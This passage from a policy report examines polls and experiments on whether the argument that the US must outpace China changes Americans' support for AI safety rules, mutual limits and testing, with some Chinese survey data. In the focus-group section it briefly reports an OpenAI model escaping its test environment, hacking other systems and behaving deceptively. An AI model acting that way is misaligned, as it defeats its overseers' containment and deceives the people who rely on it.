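The combined difference across four such forecasts was only just significant ($p = 0.040$), and expecting cooperation is different from supporting it. In a separate trial with 40 Americans, a similar scenario did not significantly change attitudes to cooperation.

A better experiment would need at least four groups. The first would read a text of similar length unrelated to AI. The second would read that safety rules slow AI development, and the third would read the same claim, plus that this lets China take the lead. Comparing the second and third groups would isolate the effect of mentioning China. The fourth would read the message about China followed by a rebuttal, to test whether the effect persists. All the messages should come from the same speaker, so that researchers don't mistake the speaker's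 appeal for the argument's, as they might in GovAI's experiment.

Including a reply to an argument could greatly change the argument's effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes surveys in which people estimated the risk from AI before and after reading an argument that AI is dangerous. When the argument came with counterarguments, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, even though they often called the argument fairly compelling. Estimates rose overall when AI Impacts removed the counterarguments.

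After reading the messages, all participants would answer separate questions about safety tests, a pause, pre-emption and mutual limits. They would also say how much they think regulation slows development, and whether a Chinese lead would be worse than unsafe AI. Researchers would need both sets of answers because a message might convince people that rules cause delays without making them more willing to give up the rules.

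The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 64% of people supported safety tests and that the message about China lowered this by 2.6 points, as much as the optimistic statement lowered support for intervention. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group, or more than 21,000 in total. They would need fewer if they also asked people for their views beforehand. To learn whether the effect lasted, they would have to contact everyone again some weeks later.

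Even this experiment would measure only the effect of hearing the race argument once more. Americans have heard it from presidents, executives and advertisements, and some people in the control group will already accept it. Years of repetition could therefore have changed public opinion even if the experiment found only a small effect.

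## What happens when people hear arguments on both sides

The closest test of how the race argument affects support for domestic AI regulation dates from May 2024. It had no control group, and participants heard no rebuttal to the argument. Later studies presented both sides of the debate over regulation but mostly left out China.

### Asking the same voters twice

*Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (America's New Majority Project, 2024) describes a before-and-after test with 2,000 registered voters. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates ran it online from 11 to 14 May 2024 with Gingrich360, former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company. They first asked whether voters preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development". Voters preferred limits by 66% to 19%, with 15% unsure.

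Two questions about China came next, judging by the order of the published results. In one, the pollsters warned that slowing down could put China ahead and asked voters which was the greater risk to Americans' safety; 43% chose a Chinese lead, 36% chose rapid development at home, and 22% didn't know. In the other, they asked how far voters trusted the Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI, and most didn't trust it at all. The pollsters then repeated their original question with the word "Now" in front.

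This time 50% wanted limits, down from 66%, and 33% wanted the fastest possible development, up from 19%. The lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17, and the share answering "don't know" rose by 2 points. The project describes the 14-point rise in support for speed as 14% of Americans changing their opinion, but that is only the net change. More people may have switched to speed while others switched away from it.

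| Group | Limits, before | Limits, after | Speed, before | Speed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 66% | 50% | 19% | 33% |
| Republicans | 66% | 50% | 19% | 35% |
| Democrats | 64% | 50% | 24% | 36% |
| Independents | 67% | 51% | 14% | 26% |
| Generation Z | 55% | 53% | 34% | 35% |
| Millennials | 60% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Generation X | 65% | 46% | 16% | 36% |
| Baby boomers and older | 73% | 52% | 14% | 30% |

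Republicans and Democrats moved by similar amounts, but support for limits fell by 21 points among baby boomers and older voters and by only 2 points among Generation Z.

The test may overstate the effect of the race argument because it had no control group to show how many people would have changed their answers anyway. The word "Now" and the two questions about China also hinted that the pollster wanted a different answer. If a control group had answered two questions about hospitals instead, and its support for limits had fallen by 5 points, the questions about China would account for 11 points of the 16-point drop.

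The age differences are some evidence that the shift was real. If repeating the question had caused most of it, Generation Z's answers should have changed too. Generation Z was also the least worried about China, with 23% calling a Chinese lead the greater risk, compared with 49% of baby boomers and older voters. However, the sample included fewer than 300 members of Generation Z, and more of them had favoured speed to begin with.

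The 16-point fall is also about six times as large as the one in the randomised experiment by Battiston and colleagues, where an optimistic statement about AI lowered support for intervention by 2.6 points. A warning about China may be more persuasive than a promise of prosperity. But some of the gap probably arises because the poll had no control group, and the pollsters measured opinion right after raising the threat, before the effect could fade. Sixteen points is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on the effect of hearing the argument once than as a typical effect.

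In the middle of the survey, 43% of voters considered a Chinese lead the greater risk, but only 33% chose speed at the end. So at least about 10% of the sample feared a Chinese lead more and still did not want the fastest possible development. Perhaps they thought that modest limits would not make America lose its lead, or they wanted to compete with China in other ways, such as through export controls.

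America's New Majority Project concludes that the threat of a Chinese lead can weaken support for restrictions, but that rapid development remains a minority position. This concession is credible because the group also warns, in the same summary, that limiting AI could let China become the world leader.

The test is now mainly of historical interest. It took place eight months before DeepSeek released R1, when China was further from taking the lead, and before two years of speeches and advertisements about the race. Americans have since also become more negative about AI. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even if it risked a Chinese lead. But Change Research asked only once, so its poll can't show how many people changed their answer because China was mentioned.

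### A debate that left out China

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the full questionnaire of a public consultation survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. The program surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025, shortly after the White House published its AI Action Plan. The respondents came from opt-in panels, and the program removed people who gave absurd answers, such as claiming to have won an Olympic gold medal in the past week.

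In a survey that took about 20 minutes, respondents first read about what AI can do, including finding tumours earlier and adding trillions of dollars to the world economy, and about its errors, biases and possible misuse. They then read a proposal to test new AI programs before companies or agencies use them for decisions that significantly affect people, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance coverage. The government or an independent body would run the tests, and a program that failed could not go into general use.

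Ten arguments followed, alternating between the two sides. Respondents rated how convincing each one was before giving a verdict on the proposal.

| Argument | Side | Convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | For | 83% | 39% |
| Companies cut corners, so caution is worth some lost innovation | For | 84% | 40% |
| AI errors have already done widespread harm | For | 84% | 47% |
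| Companies have used AI to harm customers for profit | For | 82% | 45% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse | For | 77% | 33% |
| Too much caution hurts innovation and raises prices | Against | 60% | 20% |
| Industry can test faster than government | Against | 64% | 22% |
| Existing laws already make companies liable | Against | 62% | 20% |
| Companies that harm customers will lose them | Against | 59% | 19% |
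| Federal officials could build their own bias into the tests | Against | 69% | 25% |

A majority found each argument convincing, so many people must have been convinced by arguments on both sides. For example, at least 53% found both the argument about past errors and the one about biased officials convincing (84 plus 69, minus 100). The sides differed more in the share of people who found their arguments very convincing, which was 33% to 47% for each argument for testing and 19% to 25% for each argument against.

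In the end, 79% favoured the tests and 20% opposed them. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the proposal 6 or higher, so at least 9% of respondents favoured the tests but found them tolerable at best. Between 74% and 80% favoured the other four domestic proposals, which covered audits, training data and deepfakes.

The program's press release, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins with the White House's view that regulation would stop the United States from dominating AI. Yet none of the arguments against domestic rules involved China or any other foreign competitor. The innovation argument was only that Americans could miss out on the benefits of AI. An argument against disclosing training data was that intellectual property could leak, but not that a rival country might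 get it. Among the arguments about domestic rules, international competition came up only in a supporting one, which claimed that caution would strengthen confidence in "US-made AI products". The only opposing argument about rival countries was against a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The omission matters because the program says that experts from each side reviewed the survey to make sure it presented the strongest arguments being made. By 2025 the race argument was among the most prominent arguments against regulation, and the president's plan relied on it. The program may have left it out because the survey followed up one from March 2024, and keeping the arguments similar would make the results easier to compare. The 79% is good evidence that most people still support testing after hearing arguments about innovation, bureaucracy and the free market, but it doesn't show whether they would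 after hearing the race argument.

The race argument also barely applies to the kind of AI the proposal covered. Delaying approval of a bank's loan software would do little to help China build more capable models. Respondents did not consider tests for the most advanced models, where a delay could plausibly affect which country leads.

Opponents could also object to the comparison with new drugs. It appeared in the program's neutral briefing as well as in an argument for testing, so people saw a familiar example of successful regulation before the debate started. The arguments in favour were also more concrete. One described a state system that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, some of whom lost their homes, and the opposing side had no story like this. A version with the race argument could include a concrete example for opponents, such as Moonshot's release of Kimi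 K3.

### Did the debate change anyone's mind?

The Maryland researchers asked for a verdict only after presenting the arguments, so they did not measure how much the arguments changed opinion. Their later survey allows a rough comparison. In May and June 2026 they asked 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 congressional districts about a similar proposal. The questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), explained the purpose of the tests in one sentence and gave no arguments for or against them. Support ranged from 71% to 85% across the states and districts, according to the program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

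After a full debate, 79% favoured testing, which is well inside that range, so the debate probably had little net effect. The comparison is loose because the surveys took place a year apart and the later one covered only competitive areas. The short question also mentioned only the possible benefits of testing, which could have raised support by about as much as the longer debate did.

The opposing argument that convinced the most people, about biased federal officials, may not have reduced support for testing much either. In the program's national survey of February 2026, 80% favoured creating a new federal agency for AI. Many people seem to distrust federal officials but still want them to supervise AI. Voters could likewise find the race argument convincing without changing their minds about safety tests.

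A deliberative poll, in which people discuss an issue before giving their opinions, can measure the effect of a debate better if it has a control group. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the country to discuss proposals based on a Colorado law on AI decision-making, and compared them with a control group of 273. A comparison between groups of this size would detect only a large shift, because the margin of error on a simple difference between them is about ±9 points. A larger study of the same design could test the race argument by including it in only some of the discussions.

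### Quotations without names

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested reactions to some of the industry's own words. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against pre-emption. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and extra respondents in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Respondents saw quotations from five public figures in random order, without the speakers' names.

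In his quotation, David Sacks called on the United States to do everything it could to "help our companies win", which meant "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". He added that America must have the most AI infrastructure and be the easiest place to build it. Among voters, 35% agreed, 21% disagreed and 44% did neither. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation divided voters almost evenly, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Sam Altman's prediction that AI would speed up scientific progress had slightly more support than Sacks's statement, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing.

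More people agreed with critics of the industry. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had said AI works against "the working man", and 44% agreed. Pope Leo XIV had called on AI builders to cultivate moral discernment and develop systems that show justice and reverence for life, and 60% agreed.

Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are sceptical of accelerationism, the view that AI should develop as fast as possible with few obstacles. This fits the response to Andreessen but not the response to Sacks, whose supporters outnumbered his opponents by five to three. The 60% support for the Pope doesn't show that regulation is more popular than racing either. He asked developers to be moral, and people can agree with that without supporting a law. A voter could also agree with both him and Sacks.

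Still, 35% is low for a statement that doesn't mention any protection Americans might lose through deregulation. Sacks called rules "red tape", which implies that nobody needs them, so people who would object to dropping safety tests could agree with him if they pictured pointless paperwork. On the other hand, the quotation did not name China or any other rival, so it left out the threat that gives the race argument much of its force.

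Removing the names helped people judge the arguments by their wording, but it made the test less like politics, where people often know who is speaking. A Republican who is unsure about cutting red tape may agree once she learns that the idea comes from Trump's adviser, and a Democrat may turn against it for the same reason. Toscano and Stone also measured only agreement. They did not compare support for regulation between people who had read the Sacks quotation and people who had not, as a framing experiment would.

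Support for winning the race was much lower when a pollster tied it to job losses. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people. Only 20% prioritized incentives to help America outcompete the world in AI, even if companies profited while eliminating American jobs. A majority, 58%, preferred to help workers who lost their jobs to AI, even if that limited companies' profits, and 22% weren't sure. ITIF calls this a false choice. It was certainly harsh on the pro-race side, and it concerned jobs instead of safety rules. But the result does show that few people want to win the race regardless of the consequences.

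### What moved the focus groups

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, gives some of the reasons behind such answers. Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28–29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. Dial tests are useful for finding which parts of a message fail, but focus groups are too small and unrepresentative to measure public opinion.

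The script in favour of safety rules began with problems people already knew about, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then covered catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for government action, including federal testing, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

In July the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect, but it had also rewritten other parts of the script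 between the two rounds, which may explain some of that effect.

Participants in the July groups supported the policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives accepted government action grudgingly. They distrusted bureaucracy and responded better to specific measures than to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, because companies might flout them or the government might enforce them badly. The conservatives' reaction fits the Maryland survey, in which the most convincing argument against testing was the one about biased officials, but a specific test was still popular.

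The opposing script failed in both camps. It promised dramatic gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy, and participants did not believe many of the claims. They also rejected the idea that AI would solve its own energy problem and be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious calls the script "techno-optimistic" and does not list the race argument among its arguments. Like the response to Andreessen's quotation, the script's failure shows that people respond badly to grand promises about AI, but we cannot tell from it how they would have responded to a warning about China instead.

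China came up mainly among conservatives, and some of the men worried that American rules would not bind it. The safety script partly addressed this concern by also proposing stronger export controls on AI chips. Like some of the AI Policy Institute's questions, the script therefore didn't test whether people would accept safety rules that helped China.

### Answering the race argument

The replies that worked against the innovation argument in the Maryland survey would be less effective against the race argument. Most voters seem to agree that safety is worth a delay, but that doesn't address the fear that China will use the delay to take the lead. To answer that fear, supporters of testing would need to argue that the test is too short to change who leads, that leads don't last anyway, or that China would accept limits too. No pollster appears to have measured how well any of these replies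 works.

Existing surveys allow a rough estimate of how much the race argument could reduce support for testing. In the Maryland survey, testing led by 59 points. If the argument cut that margin by 30 points, as the questions about China did in 2024, testing would still lead by 29. The loss would probably be smaller for loan and hiring software, and could be larger for tests of the most advanced models, because more people might think a delay there would help China.

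In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, voters read arguments on both sides, which is closer to a real debate. Government testing still led by 36 points, and shared international standards led by 29 despite a warning about China. The institute wrote both arguments, so its opponents might have made a stronger case. Even so, the results suggest that the race argument would be unlikely to turn a majority against safety testing if voters also heard supporters' reply.

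The race argument can persuade a substantial minority, at least for a few minutes, when people hear only that side. The net shift towards speed in 2024 was 14 points, or about one voter in seven. That isn't enough to defeat a policy with 80% support, but it could defeat a less popular one. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% chose a temporary ban when offered nothing milder. A loss of 16 points, as large as the fall in support for limits in 2024, would reduce that to 47%.

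## Distrust of China and support for mutual limits

The race argument assumes that only one side would slow down, but mutual limits would apply to both. The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not yet about limits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents at the end of a three-day summit in Washington that September. The channel does not restrict what either country may build.

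Opponents of mutual limits expect China to sign an agreement and then break it in secret. That could be worse for the United States than openly slowing down alone, because Americans would think they were keeping pace and might learn too late that they weren't. Supporters answer that an agreement would rely more on inspections than on trust. They add that losing control of AI would harm China too, so its government has its own reasons to comply.

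### How much Americans distrust China

In the America's New Majority Project poll of May 2024, 74% of registered voters did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% of voters trusted the Communist Party a great deal. The share was 16% in Generation Z, but the poll included fewer than 300 people of that age, so a few dozen careless answers could explain the higher figure.

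The survey may have added to the distrust. The pollsters named the Communist Party instead of China, and they had apparently just asked voters to think about the danger of a Chinese lead. They also asked only about compliance, without mentioning inspections or penalties. A voter who expects China to cheat whenever it can might still accept an agreement if inspectors could easily catch the cheating. That might be hard, because, as Rendall and colleagues argue, neither country can count the other's AI the way it counts missiles.

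Many of these voters also wanted limits at home. At the end of the survey, 50% still preferred limits on American AI development. Since 74% distrusted China, at least 24% of the sample must have held both views (74 plus 50, minus 100). The possibility that China would cheat is a weak objection for these voters, because they would accept limits without any promise from China.

More recent surveys about China in general don't show Americans warming to it since the spring. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 54% called China unfriendly or an enemy. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) found that the total was 60% in November and that the share choosing "enemy" had risen from 21% to 28%. Part of that rise could be chance, but the September summit evidently did not make China look friendlier. But Third Way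 (2026), a centre-left think tank, found that fewer Americans call China an enemy than three years earlier, and that the largest group sees it as a competitor.

Americans are more guarded about AI than about other dealings with China. In the May survey, 53% said that American companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies, and only 10% said they should. For medical research, 39% favoured sharing and 31% opposed it. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found a similar contrast before a 2026 summit in Beijing. It found that 66% of Americans wanted Trump to seek a deal to increase economic cooperation, while 12% wanted him to take a hard line. Even among people it classed as China hawks, 55% wanted the deal and 24% the hard line. Yet millennials and Generation Z, the most open to exporting less advanced chips, overwhelmingly rejected selling China the most advanced ones.

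People can oppose sharing AI research with China and still support a mutual cap on the computing power used to train a model. Such a cap would give China no American research or chips, although inspectors might have to look inside American data centres.

People who distrust China might even see mutual limits on AI as a way to hold it back. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, 60% of Americans favour cooperating with China when possible and limiting its influence when necessary. Mutual limits would do some of both. In another Council survey, 66% of Democrats but only 33% of Republicans chose friendly cooperation with China over actively limiting its influence. The share of Democrats choosing cooperation had risen by 19 points since 2024, so their distrust of China may have weakened since America's New Majority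 Project measured it that year.

### Would Americans accept an agreement?

The strongest evidence that Americans would support mutual limits comes from a 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. It asked whether the United States should work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. An international agency would enforce the ban. Respondents also read opposing arguments, including that the United States could give its enemies the upper hand by constraining itself and its allies.

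The argument about enemies is close to the race argument. Majorities of 60% to 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74% favoured it. At least 34% must have supported the treaty while finding the argument about enemies convincing (60 plus 74, minus 100). Support was about as high among Republicans (75%) as among Democrats (77%), although Republicans were more distrustful of China in the 2024 poll. The enforcement agency may explain why people who distrust a rival still want a treaty with it.

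Support for the treaty had fallen from 81% in March 2024. Over the same period, support for the program's five domestic proposals changed by no more than four points, so a general decline in support for regulating AI can't explain the whole drop. Perhaps the use of autonomous drones in Ukraine's war with Russia made such weapons seem more necessary.

A ban on weapons that kill without human control is also easy to support. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Of six military uses of AI, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Someone who wants to ban these weapons may not want to limit the models that companies sell to hospitals and offices.

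In a November 2023 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States and China should agree to ban AI in drone warfare. 59% said yes and 20% said no, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024). The institute released the poll about two weeks after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit near San Francisco, which may have made an agreement seem more realistic. A month earlier, 71% of the institute's respondents had disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. Many Americans evidently wanted both to restrain China's AI and to make an agreement with China about it.

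The institute's June 2026 question about shared international safety standards is more recent but less relevant. It included a warning that China would continue without restrictions, so many supporters may not have expected the standards to bind China.

In Engagious's focus groups, most of the conservative men who worried that American rules would not bind China supported a binding international agreement. This suggests they objected to the United States acting alone rather than to rules in general. But there may have been only a few of them, and they had just heard a long script in favour of safety rules. Engagious doesn't report whether they expected China to honour such an agreement.

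Surveys about international cooperation in general are weaker evidence of support for mutual limits. In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe, Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies (58% vs. 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted their country to work alone. Gallup asked about partners in building AI, and a coalition of allies could be a good way to outpace China.

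In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked who should make decisions about developing AI at or above expert level. International scientific organisations were among the top choices, along with national regulators and independent scientists. Support for giving scientists this role doesn't imply support for a treaty that the US and Chinese governments would have to negotiate and enforce.

People may also want an agreement without expecting one. In 2018, GovAI asked Americans how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on various AI problems. The average estimate ranged from 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties to 48% for value alignment, which means building AI that acts in line with human values. These estimates may partly reflect uncertainty rather than hope, since people who have no idea often choose a number near 50%. The estimates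 also predate ChatGPT and the American export controls of 2022.

In a Politico poll from September 2026, as the summit approached, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Respondents were split on whether the United States should accept a slowdown that reduced this risk but might leave it behind. People who saw the risk but were unwilling to fall behind had a reason to want China to slow down too. No published poll appears to have asked Americans whether they would accept a slowdown that China joined, or what they think of the new channel for AI incidents.

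### What people in China think

Even if Americans would accept mutual limits, China would have to accept them too. Its government does not answer to voters, but it might find limits harder to accept if its citizens saw AI as a race they had to win.

The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, published a survey conducted in April 2024 of 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious in China. About 61% disagreed that AI would be safe without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed. Although 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Optimists elsewhere tend to want less regulation.

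Only 35% of respondents supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems, while 43% opposed it. In American surveys the year before, between 51% and 61% had supported a similar pause. People can evidently think cooperation is necessary without supporting a pause, even one that would bind every country.

A survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, had a similar result. About 91% of its Chinese respondents wanted every large AI model used in social services to follow a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. Only 27% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and another 6% supported a six-month pause in all research on large models. People in China, like Americans who prefer guardrails to a ban, seem much more willing to support rules than a pause.

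Students at two elite universities in Beijing are not representative of China's 1.4 billion people. The Jamestown Foundation points out that many of them will become influential, so their opinions may matter disproportionately. They gave these answers before DeepSeek's success in 2025, which may since have made them more confident that China could win a race.

A newer survey covers a wider range of Chinese adults but includes no direct questions about AI. For the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), a Chinese survey company questioned 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Of these, 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's national security. In a pilot survey the previous summer, the share was 61%, but the researchers used the pilot to refine their questions, so different wording may explain part of the rise.

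Large majorities nevertheless thought the two countries had common interests, including in global security (71%) and technological innovation (68%). The second figure is hard to interpret because respondents could have been thinking of safety agreements, or of selling electronics to Americans or buying their chips.

The American and Chinese publics have similar general attitudes toward each other's countries. The Chicago Council report found that 60% of Americans favour cooperating with China where possible and limiting its influence where necessary, and that 61% of Chinese respondents favour treating the United States the same way. If each country expects the other to seek an advantage, both publics could want an agreement and still doubt that it would last.

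### Can Chinese respondents answer freely?

The Jamestown Foundation warns that people in China may give acceptable answers to surveys because they fear repercussions for unwelcome ones. The student survey was anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, so they may have worried that someone could trace their answers. This risk is greatest for the two results that matter most here, support for AI regulation and support for international cooperation, because students who gave those answers were agreeing with the government, which regulates AI and publicly supports international cooperation on it.

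Other answers are easier to believe because they were less safe for the students to give. The students most often chose surveillance or loss of privacy as the most concerning risk of AI, in a country whose government has invested heavily in surveillance. Some may have been thinking of companies or foreign governments, but students determined to please the authorities would probably have picked another risk. Similarly, in the Carter Center's survey, only 31% of those who considered the United States a threat said that its political values, such as democracy and human rights, were part of the threat.

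American results also make the high support for regulation less suspicious. In November 2022, 82% of American adults supported government regulation of AI, and they had nothing to fear from opposing it. The 61% support for cooperation is less certain, because pressure to agree with the government would probably raise it by an unknown amount.

The student survey asked its questions directly. A list experiment could instead estimate how many people agree with a sensitive statement without any individual revealing an opinion on it. Researchers would give half the sample four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half would see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should build powerful AI first, even if this is dangerous." If the second group's average count were 0.4 higher, about 40% of people would agree with the sensitive statement.

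Even honest answers from students would do little to reassure an American who distrusts the Communist Party. She doubts that the government would keep an agreement, and students can't promise that it would.

### Opinion in other countries

Surveys in Europe and the rest of Asia have measured attitudes related to a race, but they do not appear to have asked people whether their own country should join one. The Public First poll described by Dahlkamp found that people in key US-allied countries increasingly see China as the leader in AI. A person in Germany who holds that view could want Europe to catch up, side with the United States, or stay out of the contest. Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for international rules among people outside the two leading powers, which comes closer to answering the question, but their experiment did not mention a race.

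A threat from another country may make people more willing to accept military AI. Jungherr and colleagues found that Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of it. Across the nine countries surveyed, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military uses. The researchers suggest that some of them may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. This would fit the race argument, since people who think a technology is dangerous may want their own country to have it in case a rival does. But a survey taken at one time can't show that fear of a rival caused the support, and people who support military AI don't necessarily support lighter rules on companies.

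### Do people object to rules or to acting alone?

If the public mainly objected to the United States acting alone, limits that also applied to China should be more popular than similar limits on the United States only. No survey has asked the same people about both, so the comparison is rough.

| Survey | Date | Restraint | Who would have to comply | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Independent safety standards | AI companies; no rival mentioned | 86% | 9% |
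| America's New Majority Project | May 2024 | Limits on development, after questions about China | The United States | 50% | 33% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Shared safety standards | The United States and others, perhaps not China | 55% | 26% |
| AI Policy Institute | November 2023 | Ban on AI in drone warfare | The United States and China | 59% | 20% |
| Program for Public Consultation | July–August 2025 | Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Countries that join the treaty | 74% | – |

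In surveys that mention China, restraint seems more popular when other countries share it. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 17 points for limits on the United States, by 29 for shared standards and by 39 for the agreement with China. However, the agreement with China concerned drones, while the limits on the United States concerned AI in general, so people may have disliked military AI more. The surveys also differed in date and pollster.

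The evidence that few people object to regulation itself is much firmer. Polls that don't mention China have found only small minorities opposed to rules. By the end of the America's New Majority Project poll, 33% wanted the fastest possible development, but the questions about China may account for up to 14 points of that. Some of the other 19% may have had China in mind from the start, and others may oppose limits whatever China does.

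It is less clear that an agreement would win these people over. Voters who turned against limits because they feared a Chinese lead would still have to believe that China would comply, and three-quarters of voters in the same poll did not trust it to do so. Others support limits even if China doesn't join. They include many of the majority who told Change Research in April 2026 that they preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead.

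Pollsters could separate these groups by describing the same safety test in three ways, each to a random third of the sample. The first version would bind only American companies, the second would bind companies in both countries without inspections, and the third would add inspections in both. If support rose when China was included, even without inspections, people would mainly be objecting to the United States acting alone. If support rose only with inspections, distrust would be the main obstacle, and politicians who want mutual limits would have to explain how the United States would detect cheating.

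## Party differences, elections and legislation

Republicans care more than Democrats about leading the world in AI, but large majorities of both parties want safety rules. Few voters rank AI among their main concerns, so politicians can act on the race argument without losing many votes over it.

### Where the parties differ

In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who only lean towards each party, told Pew Research Center that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. Majorities of both groups called it at least somewhat important (86% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats), so the parties differ mainly in how strongly they feel. Democrats were more likely to think China was already ahead (43% vs. 30%), so a sense of falling behind probably doesn't explain why Republicans care more about leading.

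In the September survey that Labow describes, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The parties were much closer on safety rules in Gallup's 2025 survey, in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep such rules even if AI developed more slowly.

| Survey | Date | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | US leadership is extremely or very important | 54% | 34% | 20 |
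| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| Gallup | April–May 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if development slows | 79% | 88% | 9 |
| America's New Majority Project | May 2024 | Limit AI development, before questions about China | 66% | 64% | 2 |
| America's New Majority Project | May 2024 | Limit AI development, after questions about China | 50% | 50% | 0 |

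The 2024 test by America's New Majority Project is the best evidence on whether mentioning China widens the gap between the parties, because the same people answered before and after the mention. The gap did not widen. But Joe Biden was president then, and voters had less reason to connect racing China with the Republican Party.

The connection may be stronger now. In April 2026, Change Research asked about stricter rules that might give China the lead and found a clear difference between the parties, although more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. It reports that in March 2025 majorities in both parties had preferred stricter rules, even if these made American companies less competitive globally. If Republican support fell between those dates, one possible reason is that the later question mentioned China. Another is that Republicans had spent a year hearing their own president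 make the race argument.

The Associated Press and NORC also found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make promoting innovation a high priority, but the parties differed on competing with other countries. This suggests that Republicans are more eager than Democrats to beat rivals, but not much keener on the technology itself. The race argument therefore probably divides the parties more than it did in 2024, though no recent survey has measured how much more.

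It is also unclear whether the gap grew after Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown in September 2026. No pollster appears to have put the same question to both parties shortly before and after his remarks. Even a repeated poll would detect only a large change. If each round included 800 Republicans and 800 Democrats, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about ±7 points:

$$1.96\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.25}{800}} \approx 0.07$$

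The available polls show little sign that Trump changed public opinion overall. In *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, Rasmussen Reports found that 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI in mid-September, compared with 61% in March. In an Associated Press and NORC poll conducted from 24 to 28 September, after Trump's remarks, most Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast, and only 31% of adults approved of how he was dealing with AI. However, the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the same month, which could have hidden any effect Trump had.

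### How much voters care

In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last among 13 issues that people said they cared about, according to Gold. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had run for Congress on AI safety. He would have gained from a higher ranking for AI, so the result is fairly credible. In the same poll, voters in both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI, though people can hold that view firmly and still vote on other issues, such as the cost of living.

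Blue Rose Research had a similar result with a longer list of issues. AI ranked 29th of 39 among more than 6,000 respondents, though no other issue had gained as much importance (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Such rankings may understate AI's influence, because a voter who fears that AI will take her job might choose "jobs", and one who blames a data centre for her electricity bill might choose "cost of living".

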